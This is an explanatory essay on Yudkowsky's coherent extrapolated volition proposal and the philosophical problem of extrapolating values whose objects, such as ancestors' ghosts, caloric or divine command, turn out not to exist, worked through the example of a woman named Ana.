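# Coherent extrapolated volition and values about things that do not exist

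## The proposal, and values about things that do not exist

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for an artificial intelligence much more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). An AI with this goal would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought for longer and were more like the people they wish to be, and it would act only where those improved wishes agree. It would not follow a list of moral rules or the orders of whoever controlled it.

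Philosophers had proposed similar ideas before. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), lists three as the closest. In the reflective equilibrium of Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they fit. The ideal advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton tie a person's good to what a better-informed version of that person would recommend. Frank Jackson's moral functionalism defines a moral word by its place in a mature version of everyday moral thinking. CEV uses the same sort of idealisation for an engineering purpose and applies it to everyone alive at once.

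### What CEV asks

Yudkowsky separates the problem of choosing a machine's goal from the problem of building a machine that keeps its goal while it rewrites its own code. CEV addresses only the first. He objects to writing moral principles directly into the machine because the programmers would get some of them wrong, leave out most of what people care about, and would be unable to correct this later. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he later gave the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have told such a machine to aim for glorious deaths in battle if they had programmed it with their own values. Tarleton (2010), in a paper with the same title as the 2004 essay, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes the alternative as building a system that discovers which goals people would, on reflection, want it to have.

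Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" to distinguish what someone is after from what they ask for. He imagines a man named Fred who wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A but his volition is B, since he would have asked for B had he known. For a single person, this is extrapolated volition. The "dynamic" is Yudkowsky's name for the procedure that takes a model of Fred's mind and returns his extrapolated volition. He doesn't specify how it works, at one point calling its workings "something complicated". He does describe the result it should approximate, which is what you would think if someone put new knowledge into your mind, had you reflect for a year, and came back after you had grown up for another fifty years.

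The formula for humanity as a whole has eight clauses. It asks for our wish:

- if we "knew more", so that correcting Fred's belief about the boxes corrects his request;
- if we "thought faster", so that someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana gets the benefit of the simpler plan they would find after another week (Yudkowsky stretches the clause to cover thinking more intelligently);
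- if we "were more the people we wished we were", so that when Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the murder forms no part of his volition;
- if we "had grown up farther together", because people form their wishes by living and arguing with others, and a model of each person alone in a padded cell would get them wrong;
- where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges", so that the AI acts on wishes that different ways of extrapolating have in common, and elsewhere leaves options open for people to decide;
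- where our wishes "cohere rather than interfere", meaning that many people's extrapolated volitions agree, with more weight for strong and clear wishes, so that a firm 10% of humanity might block a weak and confused preference of 60%;
- "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so that only those desires and traits count which the person would want to count;
- "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", which allows the dynamic to rewrite or replace itself.

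Those last two clauses make the procedure depend on its own output, which could lead to a regress. Yudkowsky also describes a result using three measures that he admits are rough: muddle is how much it contradicts itself, spread is how unpredictable it is, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. He accepts that the procedure might find nothing humanity can be said to want. In that case, he wants it to fail visibly and safely rather than force an answer.

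### The initial dynamic

Yudkowsky settled on CEV as an "initial dynamic", the first procedure that the programmers supply, though the proposal is easily read as a plan for permanent government by machine. While finishing the essay, he noticed that he had been conflating the initial dynamic with CEV as a world to live in. The initial dynamic's purpose is "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". Extrapolating humanity's volition might produce a constitution, a legislature, another way of extrapolating, or a preference for no such AI at all.

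This makes the programmers' task somewhat easier, because they only need a satisfactory procedure, which can then find a better one. But the first version must be defined well enough to answer extremely complex questions, because it has to work out what should replace it. It will also have to deal with whatever confusions people have, before it has been improved at all.

Yudkowsky has since postponed CEV. In his later account on Arbital, he reserves it for people who are extremely confident that they can align a superintelligence on a complicated target, and he calls it far too challenging for a project's first attempt. He thinks the first advanced system should probably be a "Task AGI", which does some limited job, and that CEV is a candidate for the second. This is partly because CEV would give an AI an open-ended mission to pursue on its own, with a goal that refers back to itself. He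 also concedes that even terms like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden. "Knew more" looks like a plain instruction in the case of Fred and his boxes, but not when the new knowledge is that the thing somebody wanted does not exist.

### The pointers problem

Fred's diamond is in one of the boxes, but in an example from Arbital, the thing requested is unavailable, which is closer to the problem of valuing something that does not exist. A friend asks you for orange juice, the refrigerator holds only lemonade, and you bring the lemonade because your friend would have wanted it had they known. The substitution works because both are cold drinks, and your friend presumably wanted a cold drink. If someone wants a happy ghost, it is much less clear what would be a suitable substitute.

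The general form of this difficulty comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*. He treats a person as a textbook decision-maker who carries a model of the world, a set of variables X linked by cause and effect, together with a utility function u that scores how good each state of those variables is. The person chooses the action A that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

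E[u(X) | do(A)]

This is the average of u over all the ways things might turn out after A, weighted by their probability under the person's own model. Most of the variables in X are latent, meaning that the person infers them and never observes them directly. Trees, cars and a friend's happiness are all latent in this sense. The eye receives only light, and what looks like a smile may be a grimace. People care about the latent thing itself, not their estimate of it. If someone hopes that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily, a forged letter could convince them of this without fulfilling their hope.

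So u takes its inputs from the person's model. To help the person, an AI with a different model needs to know which of its own variables, or which combination of them, corresponds to each thing the person cares about. Trees recur all over the Earth, and looking at one tells you something about the next, so even an alien with a very different picture of the world could find the pattern. Wentworth thinks there is probably no such pattern to find for ghosts. The AI can then either adopt the person's model, which lets it score outcomes but makes it wrong about what happens in the world, or keep its own better model, in which case the utility function may be undefined because one of its inputs is missing. He writes that asking whether a value about ghosts is "actually satisfied" is a type error, the programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input.

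A reviewer of Wentworth's post pointed out that its set-up leaves out learning. Nobody has one fixed model of the world, and a learner's utility function ought to apply to every model the learner might come to accept. This softens the dilemma, because a person who has always allowed for the possibility that there are no ghosts may well have wishes about that case too. But the reviewer's own formal version keeps a basic ontology that never changes, and it requires a mapping from every later hypothesis back into that ontology, since otherwise the values would lose their meaning. The mapping must therefore cover a world without ghosts, and the person may never have decided what such a world corresponds to in the basic ontology.

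### Three defects

A person's ontology is the set of kinds of thing they use to describe the world. A false ontology contains things that do not exist, or that could not exist as the person conceives them. Contributors to the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the writing on this subject has appeared, use "ontological crisis" to mean what an agent goes through when its ontology changes, and give a believer's loss of faith in God as the human example. An ontology can be false in several ways, some of which leave more for an extrapolation to use than others.

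Heat is the mild case. Physicists once thought it was a fluid, caloric, and later learned that it is the disordered motion of particles. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes a thought experiment about people who value warmth in the world for its own sake. These people need not lose anything they value when they learn what heat is. Warm water is still warm, and they were only wrong about what its warmth consists of. Their concept always had a referent, a thing in the world that it picks out.

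Ghosts presumably do not exist. We can still say roughly what a world with ghosts would be like and what it would take for them to be happy there, so wanting ghosts to be happy is an intelligible value. Another of Arbital's examples similarly involves someone who holds that goodness is whatever God wants and then concludes that there is no God.

Some notions of free will have a worse problem than that, because they seem incoherent. On one such notion, a free choice must have no prior causes, must not be an accident, and must still flow from the chooser's character. It is hard to see how any world could contain such a choice, and asking what someone would want in a world that did is a bit like asking about the largest whole number. According to Arbital, free will "seems impossible to define" coherently, although people feel strongly that it matters to moral responsibility. Many philosophers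 would object that free will, properly understood, is not so strange. Even if they are right, the incoherent case arises as long as some people care about the version described here.

Which defect a value has can depend on how one describes the value. Suppose one of the lovers of warmth had read the old physics and decided that caloric itself was precious. This person's value has a referent if its object is warmth, but not if its object is caloric. Physics can show that caloric does not exist, but it cannot settle which description to use, so someone has to decide what the value should concern from now on. Any such decision about a value whose object is missing or incoherent is a repair, including the decision to drop the value. Yudkowsky prefers a repair he calls "rescue", which moves the value onto whatever real thing its object turns out to consist of.

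### Ana's offerings

Ana spends a tenth of her income on offerings because she wants the ghosts of her ancestors to be content. This example assumes that ghosts do not exist. Ana wants her ancestors to be content, not just to have peace of mind herself, so she would turn down a pill that made her feel certain of their contentment but did nothing for them.

Even if ghosts do not exist and so cannot be unhappy, an AI that ignores them may remove the stated reason for other values. Abram Demski (2021) discusses this in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, describing people who cite their ancestors' ghosts to explain why one should be honest, work hard and not murder relatives. Nearly everyone these people know tries to keep the ghosts happy. Ana's values need not depend on ghosts this heavily for the difficulty to arise. A commenter on Demski's post points out that somebody who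 lights incense for ghosts behaves just like somebody who does it to fit in or because they enjoy incense. If there are no ghosts, the commenter suggests, the behaviour must have other explanations, some of which may be at least "a little value-shaped". The same could be true of Ana, whatever reasons she sincerely gives.

Under the clause "knew more", the dynamic gives Ana the truth about ghosts, but the clause does not specify what she should want next. The 2004 essay briefly discusses one such case. Fred hopes to become a "celestial being of pure energy" who hates no one, and Yudkowsky supposes that this wish would deepen over the years even after Fred learned that celestial beings are a myth. Part of Fred's wish can still be met, because a man can give up hating people without turning into pure energy. Ana's wish is harder to divide in this way, because it is about how particular people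 are faring, and those people are gone. She might find that honouring their memory was near enough, want the money for her children, or feel that she had been wrong and stop. Does her present mind already settle what she would want? Does the answer come from Ana, the programmers who wrote the dynamic, or the AI that runs it?

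## What learning the truth does to such a value

The clause "knew more" covers only one of the three directions in which Arbital describes extrapolating a single person. The other two are considering more arguments and gaining more self-knowledge and self-control. To see the effect of knowledge alone, suppose Ana learns that there are no ghosts and nothing else about her changes.

### The diamond in the other box

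When Fred learns which box holds the diamond, the correction changes the means and leaves the goal alone.

Yudkowsky gives four ways of saying what would be wrong with handing Fred box A:

- Fred would be disappointed when he opened it, and happier with box B.
- He would predictably look back and wish he had chosen B.
- He wanted the box with the diamond in it, and chose A only because he guessed that was the one.
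- If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B.

These claims concern a feeling, a later judgment, a goal and a hypothetical choice. They all favour box B, so nobody has to decide which matters most to helping Fred.

Making offerings won't reveal Ana's mistake to her the way opening an empty box would reveal Fred's, so she could go on making them all her life without being disappointed. Whether she would regret them depends on whether she ever learns the truth, and on what she wants by then. She wanted her ancestors to be content, and no other use of the money would achieve that either. There may well be a fact about what she would choose if she knew the truth. But you can't work it out from her goal and the corrected belief, as you can with Fred, because her goal no longer favours any choice over another.

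Yudkowsky also lists ways someone might help Fred, such as handing him box B, letting him look inside both boxes, or quietly moving the diamond into box A. Most would be pointless if there were no diamond. Someone who wants to help Ana has no object to give her, but can tell her the truth or leave her alone.

### Ends that rest on a belief

The clause would work for Ana as it does for Fred if her offerings served some further end. Wentworth mentions perpetual motion machines as another concept that probably matches nothing in the world. One inventor might want such a machine to light his village cheaply. There is a box B for him, because a waterwheel could do the same job. Another inventor might want the machine for itself, as a marvel that runs forever without a source of energy, and a waterwheel would be no use to him.

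Ana might likewise be making offerings to bring her family together or to protect her children from illness, and an AI could then look for a better way to do those things. She might not know her own motives. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants green shoes outlawed, supposedly out of kindness, but who would change their mind if a printout of their emotions showed them their bitterness towards people who wear them. A similar printout for Ana might show that she was mostly afraid of what her relatives would say. Or it might show that she wants what she says she wants. The rest of this section assumes that it would, since Ana would refuse the pill that offered her nothing but peace of mind.

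Ana wants her ancestors' contentment for its own sake, but she probably wouldn't have formed this wish if she had never believed they were still around. It's easy to mistake a wish that depends on a belief for a wish for a mere means, because Fred's request for box A is both. He asks for the box because of his guess about the diamond, and if he learns the guess is wrong, he still wants the diamond and can make a new request. If Ana loses her belief, she has no further goal behind her wish that could lead her to a new one.

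Neil Sinhababu's *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (2008) defends a principle, in the tradition of David Hume, that makes this difficulty more general: reasoning can change a desire only if a desire is among its starting points. If this is right, the news about ghosts can't by itself give Ana anything new to want. Her next wish must come from other things she already wants or from a change that isn't reasoning, such as grief or the fading of a habit. Philosophers in the tradition of Kant reject the principle and think that reason alone can give someone an aim. Even so, it would be strange to claim that the absence of ghosts is a reason to want anything in particular. On either view, the dynamic has to draw on more of Ana's mind than her wish about ghosts and the belief it corrects.

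### "If there are ghosts, let them be content"

The simplest reply is that Ana needs no new wish. One commenter on Wentworth's post says they don't see what the crisis is supposed to be. They want ghosts to be happy if ghosts exist, and they can want this while believing there are none. If Ana's wish was conditional in this way, learning the truth doesn't damage it, but only means that it has nothing to apply to.

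Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley's theory of desire fits this reply. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a philosophy blog post, sets out and criticises their theory. They argue that a desire relates a person to two propositions: its object and a condition that must hold for the desire to apply at all. Suppose a child wants Santa to have a nice Christmas. Santa does not exist, but it would be odd to say that the child's desire has been frustrated. McDaniel and Bradley say that it is cancelled, like a conditional bet that nobody wins or loses because its condition was never met. The blogger suggests that a utilitarian who wants to satisfy as many desires as possible could count a fulfilled desire as good, a thwarted one as bad and a cancelled one as neither.

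The blogger also thinks people are tempted to see conditions in desires that have none. Someone who says they want tea on condition that there is sugar actually wants tea with sugar, and if there is no sugar, they don't get what they wanted. The test is whether going without is in some sense bad from the person's own point of view. Ana could be like the child or like the tea drinker. If she only wanted her grandmother to be well wherever she was, the truth cancels her wish. But if she also wanted her grandmother to be somewhere, the truth defeats her wish, and she has something to grieve over. Most people who have buried a parent are probably closer to the tea drinker.

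The answer to the narrower question of whether to keep making offerings doesn't depend on which description is right. Suppose that an offering makes the ghosts content if they exist, that their contentment is worth 10 to Ana, and that each offering leaves her living relatives worse off by 1. All numbers in this example are illustrative. Let c be the value she places on a world without ghosts, considering only her concern for her ancestors.

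| | Ghosts exist | No ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Ana makes the offering | 10 − 1 | c − 1 |
| Ana keeps the money | 0 | c |

If Ana's credence in ghosts (the probability she gives to their existing) is p, her expected utilities are:

Offering: 10p + (1 − p)c − 1

No offering: (1 − p)c

The term with c appears in both lines, so it cancels when she compares them. She should make the offering only if 10p is greater than 1, that is, if p is above 0.1. The value of c affects how much she has lost if there are no ghosts, but not what she should do with the money.

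This assumes that Ana can't change whether ghosts exist. A commenter on *Desires with Presuppositions* points out that preferring one outcome to another when a condition holds doesn't tell you how either compares with the condition failing. Ana's conditional wish ranks contented ghosts above discontented ones, but it doesn't rank either above having no ghosts. This makes no difference to Ana, but an AI that could produce something ghost-like would need to know whether she wanted it to.

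### The last one in a million

At p = 0, the ghosts contribute the same amount whatever Ana does, so they don't affect what she should do. Only the burden on her relatives is left, so she should stop, as we would expect from the conditional reply. In practice this is the same as dropping the value, although nobody has had to declare it mistaken.

It is less clear that p would be exactly zero, because evidence against ghosts would normally make Ana's credence very small without eliminating it. Suppose it falls to one in a million, but she thinks neglected ancestors suffer terribly and gives their contentment a weight of 10,000,000. The product is 10, which is still more than the cost of 1, so she should keep making offerings even though she has almost entirely stopped believing in ghosts.

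How low her credence goes depends partly on what it means to know more. Murphy (1999) discusses philosophers who think that a person's good depends on what they would desire under better conditions. He finds that they widely agree that those conditions should include better information, but agree less about how much. Henry Sidgwick and Peter Railton require full or perfect information, while Richard Brandt requires only knowledge of established facts. A fully informed Ana would know that there are no ghosts, because the example stipulates it. If she knew only the established facts, she might have excellent evidence against ghosts but no proof. A real AI would be in much the same position, since it could give its model of Ana only its best estimate.

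One could avoid the result by capping how much any single concern can weigh. With a cap of 100,000, the weight multiplied by Ana's credence is 0.1, and her relatives keep the money. But whoever sets the cap decides how much Ana may care about her ancestors. Another approach is to allow for ghosts who would be offended by offerings. Suppose Ana's credence in grateful ghosts is 0.000001 and her credence in equally important offended ones is 0.0000009. The difference is 0.0000001, which multiplied by 10,000,000 gives 1, exactly the cost of an offering.

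But it's hard to see where such figures could come from. Another commenter under Wentworth's post suggests that the AI should do whatever would make ghosts happy if they were real, and that in the worst case the only source of information on how ghosts work is the person's own extrapolated beliefs. The AI would then have to rely on Ana's tradition to learn what ghosts like, after correcting her belief in that tradition.

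The arithmetic also requires a world in which the condition holds. Someone might want people to receive praise only for choices that are free in the incoherent sense. If no such choice is possible, we can't fill in the column for worlds that contain one. Assigning those worlds a probability of zero doesn't help, because there is no outcome whose value we could multiply by zero.

### When most values depend on ghosts

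In the same discussion, someone grants that the conditional reply works for a single wish about ghosts, then asks about a person whose belief system justifies almost everything by its effect on the ancestors. If this person's honesty amounts to "if my ancestors are watching, let me be honest", then learning that no ancestors are watching cancels that too, along with their diligence and care for their family. An AI that followed the conditional reading would have almost nothing left to act on.

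In that case, Demski writes, the person would be left enjoying physical pleasure, beauty and non-ceremonial dancing. He thinks they might instead keep their values and discard the explanation, or try to separate what they would have come to value anyway from what the belief in ghosts had distorted. Anyone who treats all of the person's values as conditional is assuming the bleakest of these reactions.

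Perhaps few people have values that depend so completely on ghosts. A mother can say that she feeds her children for her ancestors' sake, but she would probably feed them anyway. She can cite a belief as her reason for caring even if her caring doesn't depend on it. *Desires with Presuppositions* describes a way to tell the difference in ordinary cases. If you want ice cream later, you can ask yourself now whether you would want to have it even if you no longer felt like it. You wouldn't, so your desire is conditional. We could similarly ask Ana, while she still believes in ghosts, whether she would want her children to be honest if there weren't any. If she says yes, the value she places on honesty was never conditional on ghosts.

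But the question about ice cream is easy because everyone knows what it is like to stop wanting some. Demski imagines a person who couldn't answer the question about ghosts. They would eventually find something to believe and something to do, and an AI might predict what, but they don't currently trust that this reaction would be a good one. They would want to think carefully about what counts as good reasoning in a world without ghosts. Demski says such a person needs "philosophical help". For them, knowing more would have to come with the other directions of extrapolation, because they would not accept what they first wanted on hearing the truth as their values.

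The conditional reading also cancels values it shouldn't when a thing exists but differs from what people supposed. Demski's example is depression, which people talk about as though it were a single hidden condition. Many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that strongly reinforce one another. Someone who wanted to rid the world of depression wouldn't lose interest on hearing this, so their wish can't have been conditional on depression being exactly as they conceived it. It's hard to say how wrong they would have to be about depression before learning the truth cancelled the wish.

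### The celestial being

Fred's hope to become a celestial being survives after he stops believing the myth, and Yudkowsky writes in the 2004 essay that "this desire" will keep growing. The hope comes up in the story of Steve, whom Fred claims he must kill because Steve hurts other people. This claim is only a rationalisation of Fred's hatred, and an extrapolated Fred with less hatred is horrified that he ever wanted to kill Steve.

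It isn't obvious which part of Fred's hope Yudkowsky means. Fred's literal desire is to become a celestial being, and it would be odd if this grew stronger once he knew that no such beings exist. The example makes sense if the desire that grows is his wish to be free of hatred. In that case, Yudkowsky has split the hope in two and assumed that Fred really wanted to be free of hatred, and that pure energy was only how he pictured it.

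Another man could express the same hope with the reasons reversed. Suppose he longs to be made of light and live forever, and wants to stop hating people because he has heard that celestial beings don't hate. When he learns that celestial beings are a myth, he loses his reason to work on his temper. His hope was as sincere as Fred's and he learns the same fact, but unlike Fred's, his wish to be free of hatred fades.

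Unlike him, Fred has another reason to want to be free of hatred. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and because this belief isn't about celestial beings, he keeps it when he stops believing the myth. If this is why his wish survives, his case fits Sinhababu's principle, since his new aim comes partly from something he already cared about. Yudkowsky doesn't give this as the reason. He stipulates that the wish grows, as a fact about Fred's psychology, and a dynamic would have to establish such facts for each person.

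The part of the value that survives may also not be the admirable part. Fred might have looked forward to celestial life because celestial beings punish the wicked, and his wish to punish people could likewise outlast the myth if his other beliefs supported it. Learning that celestial beings don't exist wouldn't make him less vindictive, so to discount that wish, the dynamic would have to rely on his wish to be a better person or on what he would conclude after more argument.

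## Ways to reinterpret a value whose object is missing

Given the truth about ghosts, Ana's wish no longer favours any choice. For cases like hers, Yudkowsky recommends in his account of rescue on Arbital that when X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X. He models this on a rule for scientific theories called "saving the phenomena", under which a new theory must account for the ordinary observations people have already made. Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre still had to explain why it appears to rise and set. Likewise, he thinks, someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter should still prefer it after learning what heat is. He offers this as advice and doesn't claim that people always follow it.

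### Heat and moving particles

The people who value warmth for its own sake might not welcome the news that heat is moving particles. Imagining moving particles doesn't feel warm to them, however fast the particles go. Some are horrified and conclude that the universe contains no heat, only particles without any temperature, and that their sense of heat was an illusion. Others keep valuing warmth and make a habit of imagining it whenever they think of moving particles.

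Both groups accept the same physics. Yudkowsky argues that "there is really no such thing as heat" goes further than what physicists found, which is that heat isn't one of the basic ingredients of the universe. To despair at this finding, one must also believe that only basic ingredients can be valuable, which is a claim about what to value that physics didn't establish. He also thinks it would be strange to demand that the lowest level of physics match the picture of the world that people are born with. Nobody grieves on learning that a sock is only woven threads, because anyone can see how the threads make up the sock. It is harder to see how moving particles amount to heat, and harder still to see how a brain gives rise to a mind, but he thinks the same argument applies.

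Some discoveries require more than transferring a value directly. Suppose these people had always valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire as the same thing, then learned that the two are physically quite different. They could go on valuing both, as two kinds of warmth, or decide that the discovery changes how they feel about peppers.

### Three agents

Yudkowsky doesn't think this argument would persuade everyone. He compares three agents. The first is a confused person who has feelings about warmth, can't fit them to the physics, and wants to resolve the tension. The second has erased every feeling about warmth and doesn't want any back. The third feels about disordered motion exactly as the first feels about warmth. Yudkowsky admits that the second and third agents are both consistent, since neither wants to change what it wants. So a confused person who asks only to be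 consistent has no reason to become one rather than the other.

These two agents also could not convert each other. The agent without the value would respond to praise of heat as most of us would respond to praise of paperclips. Only the confused person is open to persuasion, and only by an appeal to feelings they have now. Yudkowsky appeals to those feelings by arguing that it isn't especially sensible to end up as an agent for whom everything is worth zero. He accepts that this looks circular, because the "should" in "we should rescue our values" is one of the notions he thinks need rescuing. He answers that someone who has carried out the rescue can look back and approve of it, but by his own account, someone who has erased the feelings can also approve of having done so.

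He finds it somewhat comforting that humans can't edit their own minds. Someone persuaded to give up on warmth still has the old feelings and may "snap out of it". A dynamic might remove this protection, because it could make a change to its model of a person that the person could only aspire to.

Ana is a harder case than the lovers of warmth. It's easy to describe an Ana who is confused about ghosts, or one who has stopped caring about them and spends the money on her children. It's harder to describe one who has moved her value to something else, because physics doesn't supply a single candidate as it does for heat. She might care instead about her grandmother's memory, her living relatives, or the family's good name, and any of these would make her consistent. Yudkowsky's appeal also has less force for her, because she would still love her children if she dropped her wish about ghosts,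 so she wouldn't be left valuing nothing.

He also suggests recognising a good rescue by asking what you would have thought if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told you to be upset about it. People who had always known that heat is moving particles would probably value it anyway. If Ana had always known that there are no ghosts, she would probably still visit her grandmother's grave, but it's hard to see why she would want ghosts to be content. The test therefore seems to favour dropping most of her value.

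### Caloric, God and the Hive Queen

A value can also rest on a theory, like that of the lover of warmth who decided that caloric itself was precious. When caloric turns out not to exist, they could look for whatever most resembles it, which Yudkowsky suggests might be electricity. He thinks they would do better to return to the feeling about warmth they had before they heard of caloric, and fit that feeling to the new physics. He calls this rewinding. They adopted the theory about caloric because of a factual mistake, so they don't need to preserve it.

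He applies the same reasoning to the believer in divine command, who identified goodness with God's will and then lost God. This person has three options:

- They can despair over the gap that God has left.
- They can keep the theory and attach it to the nearest thing to a God that exists.
- They can give up the theory, return to the feelings they had before it, and fit those to a world without God.

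As with heat, Arbital treats each option as consistent, so someone who had fully adopted one would not want to switch to another. Yudkowsky expects a confused person to find despair the least appealing, and to prefer returning to the earlier feelings over finding a substitute for God. Without God, the theory would have to change much more than the feelings to fit the world.

But there may be no earlier feelings to go back to. He imagines aliens who are born with the sense that their Hive Queen knows everything and that whatever she commands is right. One of them starts to suspect that she isn't omniscient. This alien didn't reason its way into the belief, so it can't retrace its steps. It could decide to obey queens who know a great deal, or it could try to build a queen who knows as much as possible. (Yudkowsky adds that the aliens would more likely ask the Hive Queen what to do.)

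If Ana despaired, she would still want her ancestors to be content but know that nothing could make them so. If she looked for the nearest thing to a ghost, she might settle on a shrine full of photographs. With a powerful enough AI, she could do as the aliens might and create the missing thing, in her case a simulation of her grandmother that enjoyed receiving offerings. However accurate the simulation was, it would remain unclear whether it was her grandmother. If she went back to her earlier feelings, she would presumably find that she loved her grandmother and misses her. These feelings might lead her to tend the grave or be kinder to living relatives, but they don't obviously call for a tenth of her income.

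It isn't clear that Ana can go back. She resembles the lover of caloric if she formed her wish as an adult, after someone taught her a doctrine about the dead, but she is more like the aliens if she has felt since infancy that the dead are still in the house. A dynamic would have to determine which is true of her, and Ana herself may not know.

### Which moral theories to keep

Yudkowsky doesn't want to undo every moral theory. His example is Alice, who believes that property should change hands only by consent. She came to this view from a natural sense that effort deserves reward, and from facts her parents taught her about how much worse East Germany's economy did than West Germany's. Then she learns that property is made of atoms and that her own body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. She could give up on ownership or rethink it from scratch, but she could also decide that atoms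 can be owned and that she needn't worry much about the ones she breathes out. As far as she can tell, no false belief led her to the theory, so she has no mistake to undo.

Where to draw the line is unsettled. Arbital lists three rules that someone might reasonably give to a superintelligence:

- Preserve a person's explicit moral theories unless doing so takes an enormous stretch.
- Be sceptical of explicit theories that the person reached by fragile reasoning, even if they would be easy to preserve.
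- Extrapolate only the intuitions that the person had before any theory.

Two arguments favour preserving theories. The first is that a rescue should leave people's views mostly unchanged, except where it has clearly corrected an error. If Alice thought that some things were right by their nature, and this notion of rightness needs repair, it doesn't follow that she must also lose her views on property, even though she stated them using the word "should". The second is that an extrapolation is supposed to help her, and she would hardly feel helped if an adviser discarded a theory she cherished when it contained no factual mistake.

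Yudkowsky thinks people are very bad at constructing moral theories. He guesses that the great majority of existing theories are incoherent, evil or both, and that people may choose their principles by how strongly they support a favoured group. An extrapolation dynamic that preserved all these theories might find nothing that people agree on.

Yudkowsky counters that much of what people find most precious in themselves is explicit theory. No baby is born believing that all sapient beings should have rights. People may have come to believe it through factual mistakes, such as the belief that God created all human souls equal and loves them equally. He says that Christian theology was historically an important cause of the growth of anti-slavery sentiment. If the theology is false, an extrapolation that undid every conclusion people had reached through it might undo their opposition to slavery.

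Opposition to slavery is a serious problem for rewinding. Someone who opposed slavery because they believed in equal souls and someone who loved caloric both got their values from a false belief. If the origin of a value decides whether to keep it, both values should go. Most of us want to keep the opposition to slavery, and we can say that it now has many arguments that don't depend on souls. But the people who find those arguments convincing mostly oppose slavery already, and someone who had never believed in equal souls might not have come to the same view. For the same reason, asking what you would think if you had always known the truth might give a terrible answer here, although it worked well for heat.

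Yudkowsky finally argues that the right rule may depend on how the results turn out. Extrapolating from raw feelings might produce selfish, rather angry people. Preserving theories might produce a mess of claims about who is going to Hell and how bad capitalism is. Nobody can compute either result today, so he suggests letting one person look at the outcomes before the choice is final.

Ana's explicit theory is that the living owe care to the dead who raised them. If the dynamic preserves theories wherever it can, she may keep this one, although "care" would have to mean something like honouring their wishes. If the dynamic discounts fragile reasoning, the result depends on how she came to hold the theory. Her parents told her, and nobody she knew disagreed. That sounds fragile, but she learned to be honest in the same way. If the dynamic uses only her earliest intuitions, she would keep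 her love and grief but lose the duty to the dead. Ana could therefore end up with anything from a lifelong duty to none, depending on which rule the programmers chose.

### What a ghost could consist of

The idea of heat can be rescued because moving particles do what heat was supposed to do. Fast-moving water molecules break the bonds that hold an ice cube together, and collisions pass motion from hot objects to cold ones. A ghost was also supposed to do several things, but no single real thing does them all.

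| What Ana thought ghosts did | What does it instead |
|---|---|
| Made the floor creak at night | Timber cooling |
| Made her grandmother seem near | Ana's memory |
| Kept the relatives honest | The relatives' belief in ghosts |
| Were content or unhappy | Nothing |

Ana's wish concerns the last row. The items above it can't replace what is missing there, because creaking timber and memories don't combine into someone who could be content. They explain why Ana believed in ghosts, but ghosts don't consist of them in the way that heat consists of motion. The rule that Y inherits the value when X turns out to consist of Y therefore doesn't apply, and it includes no instructions for cases where it doesn't.

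Yudkowsky sometimes concludes that an intuition can't be rescued, but Arbital's article on extrapolated volition presents the whole theory as a rescue of the notion of rightness. People feel that they can be wrong about what is right, and that a pill that made murder seem right wouldn't make it right. Yudkowsky doubts that rightness is a basic property of acts, but points out that the number of apples on a table has the same two features, since you can miscount the apples and no pill will change how many there are. He proposes that rightness is the output of a function far more complicated than counting, which human brains compute imperfectly.

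The intuition that a valid moral argument must be able to persuade anyone doesn't fit. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would ignore every moral argument without any error in reasoning, so to keep the intuition we would have to say that there are no valid moral arguments. He gives it up because keeping it would mean losing everything else we believe about rightness. Ana doesn't have this reason to give up her wish, since keeping it costs her only some money and doesn't conflict with her other values.

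### When something is near enough

Philosophers of science have a more exact account of when a word from a mistaken theory still names something. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis (1970) considers a theory that explains its new words only by what it claims about them, using words people already understood. Replacing each new word with a variable turns the theory into a description that things in the world may or may not satisfy. If exactly one set of things satisfies it, the new words name those things. If nothing does, they name nothing, as in Lewis's example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

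Few theories are right in every detail, so Lewis allows that a word might name whatever comes nearest to satisfying the theory, "if it comes near enough". He suggests replacing the theory in such cases with a slightly weaker one that the thing does satisfy. He sets the complication aside without saying how near is near enough.

We can try this on Ana's beliefs, although Lewis had scientific theories in mind. She thinks there is something, g, such that:

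1. g has outlived her grandmother's body;
2. g has her grandmother's memories and character;
3. g can be content or unhappy;
4. g is content when the family makes offerings.

Nothing satisfies all four conditions. Her grandmother's diary satisfies two, since it has outlived her and, in a loose sense, holds her memories. Ana's living family satisfies three, since they have also outlived her grandmother, can be content, and enjoy the feast that goes with the offerings. On a simple count, her aunts and cousins are the nearest thing to her grandmother's ghost, which is obviously not what Ana meant. She cares most about the second condition, but counting weights all four equally. One could weight them differently, but then the weights would determine the substitute.

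Weakening the theory until something satisfied it wouldn't help much. If Ana's ghost only had to satisfy the first condition and preserve some trace of her grandmother, then the diary, the photographs and the shape of her cousin's nose would all qualify. Lewis holds that when several things satisfy a theory, its terms name none of them, because any choice would be arbitrary. So he would probably say that "ghost" names nothing, either because no candidate comes close enough to fitting the theory or because too many do. A philosopher of science can accept that answer, but a dynamic still has to determine what Ana wants.

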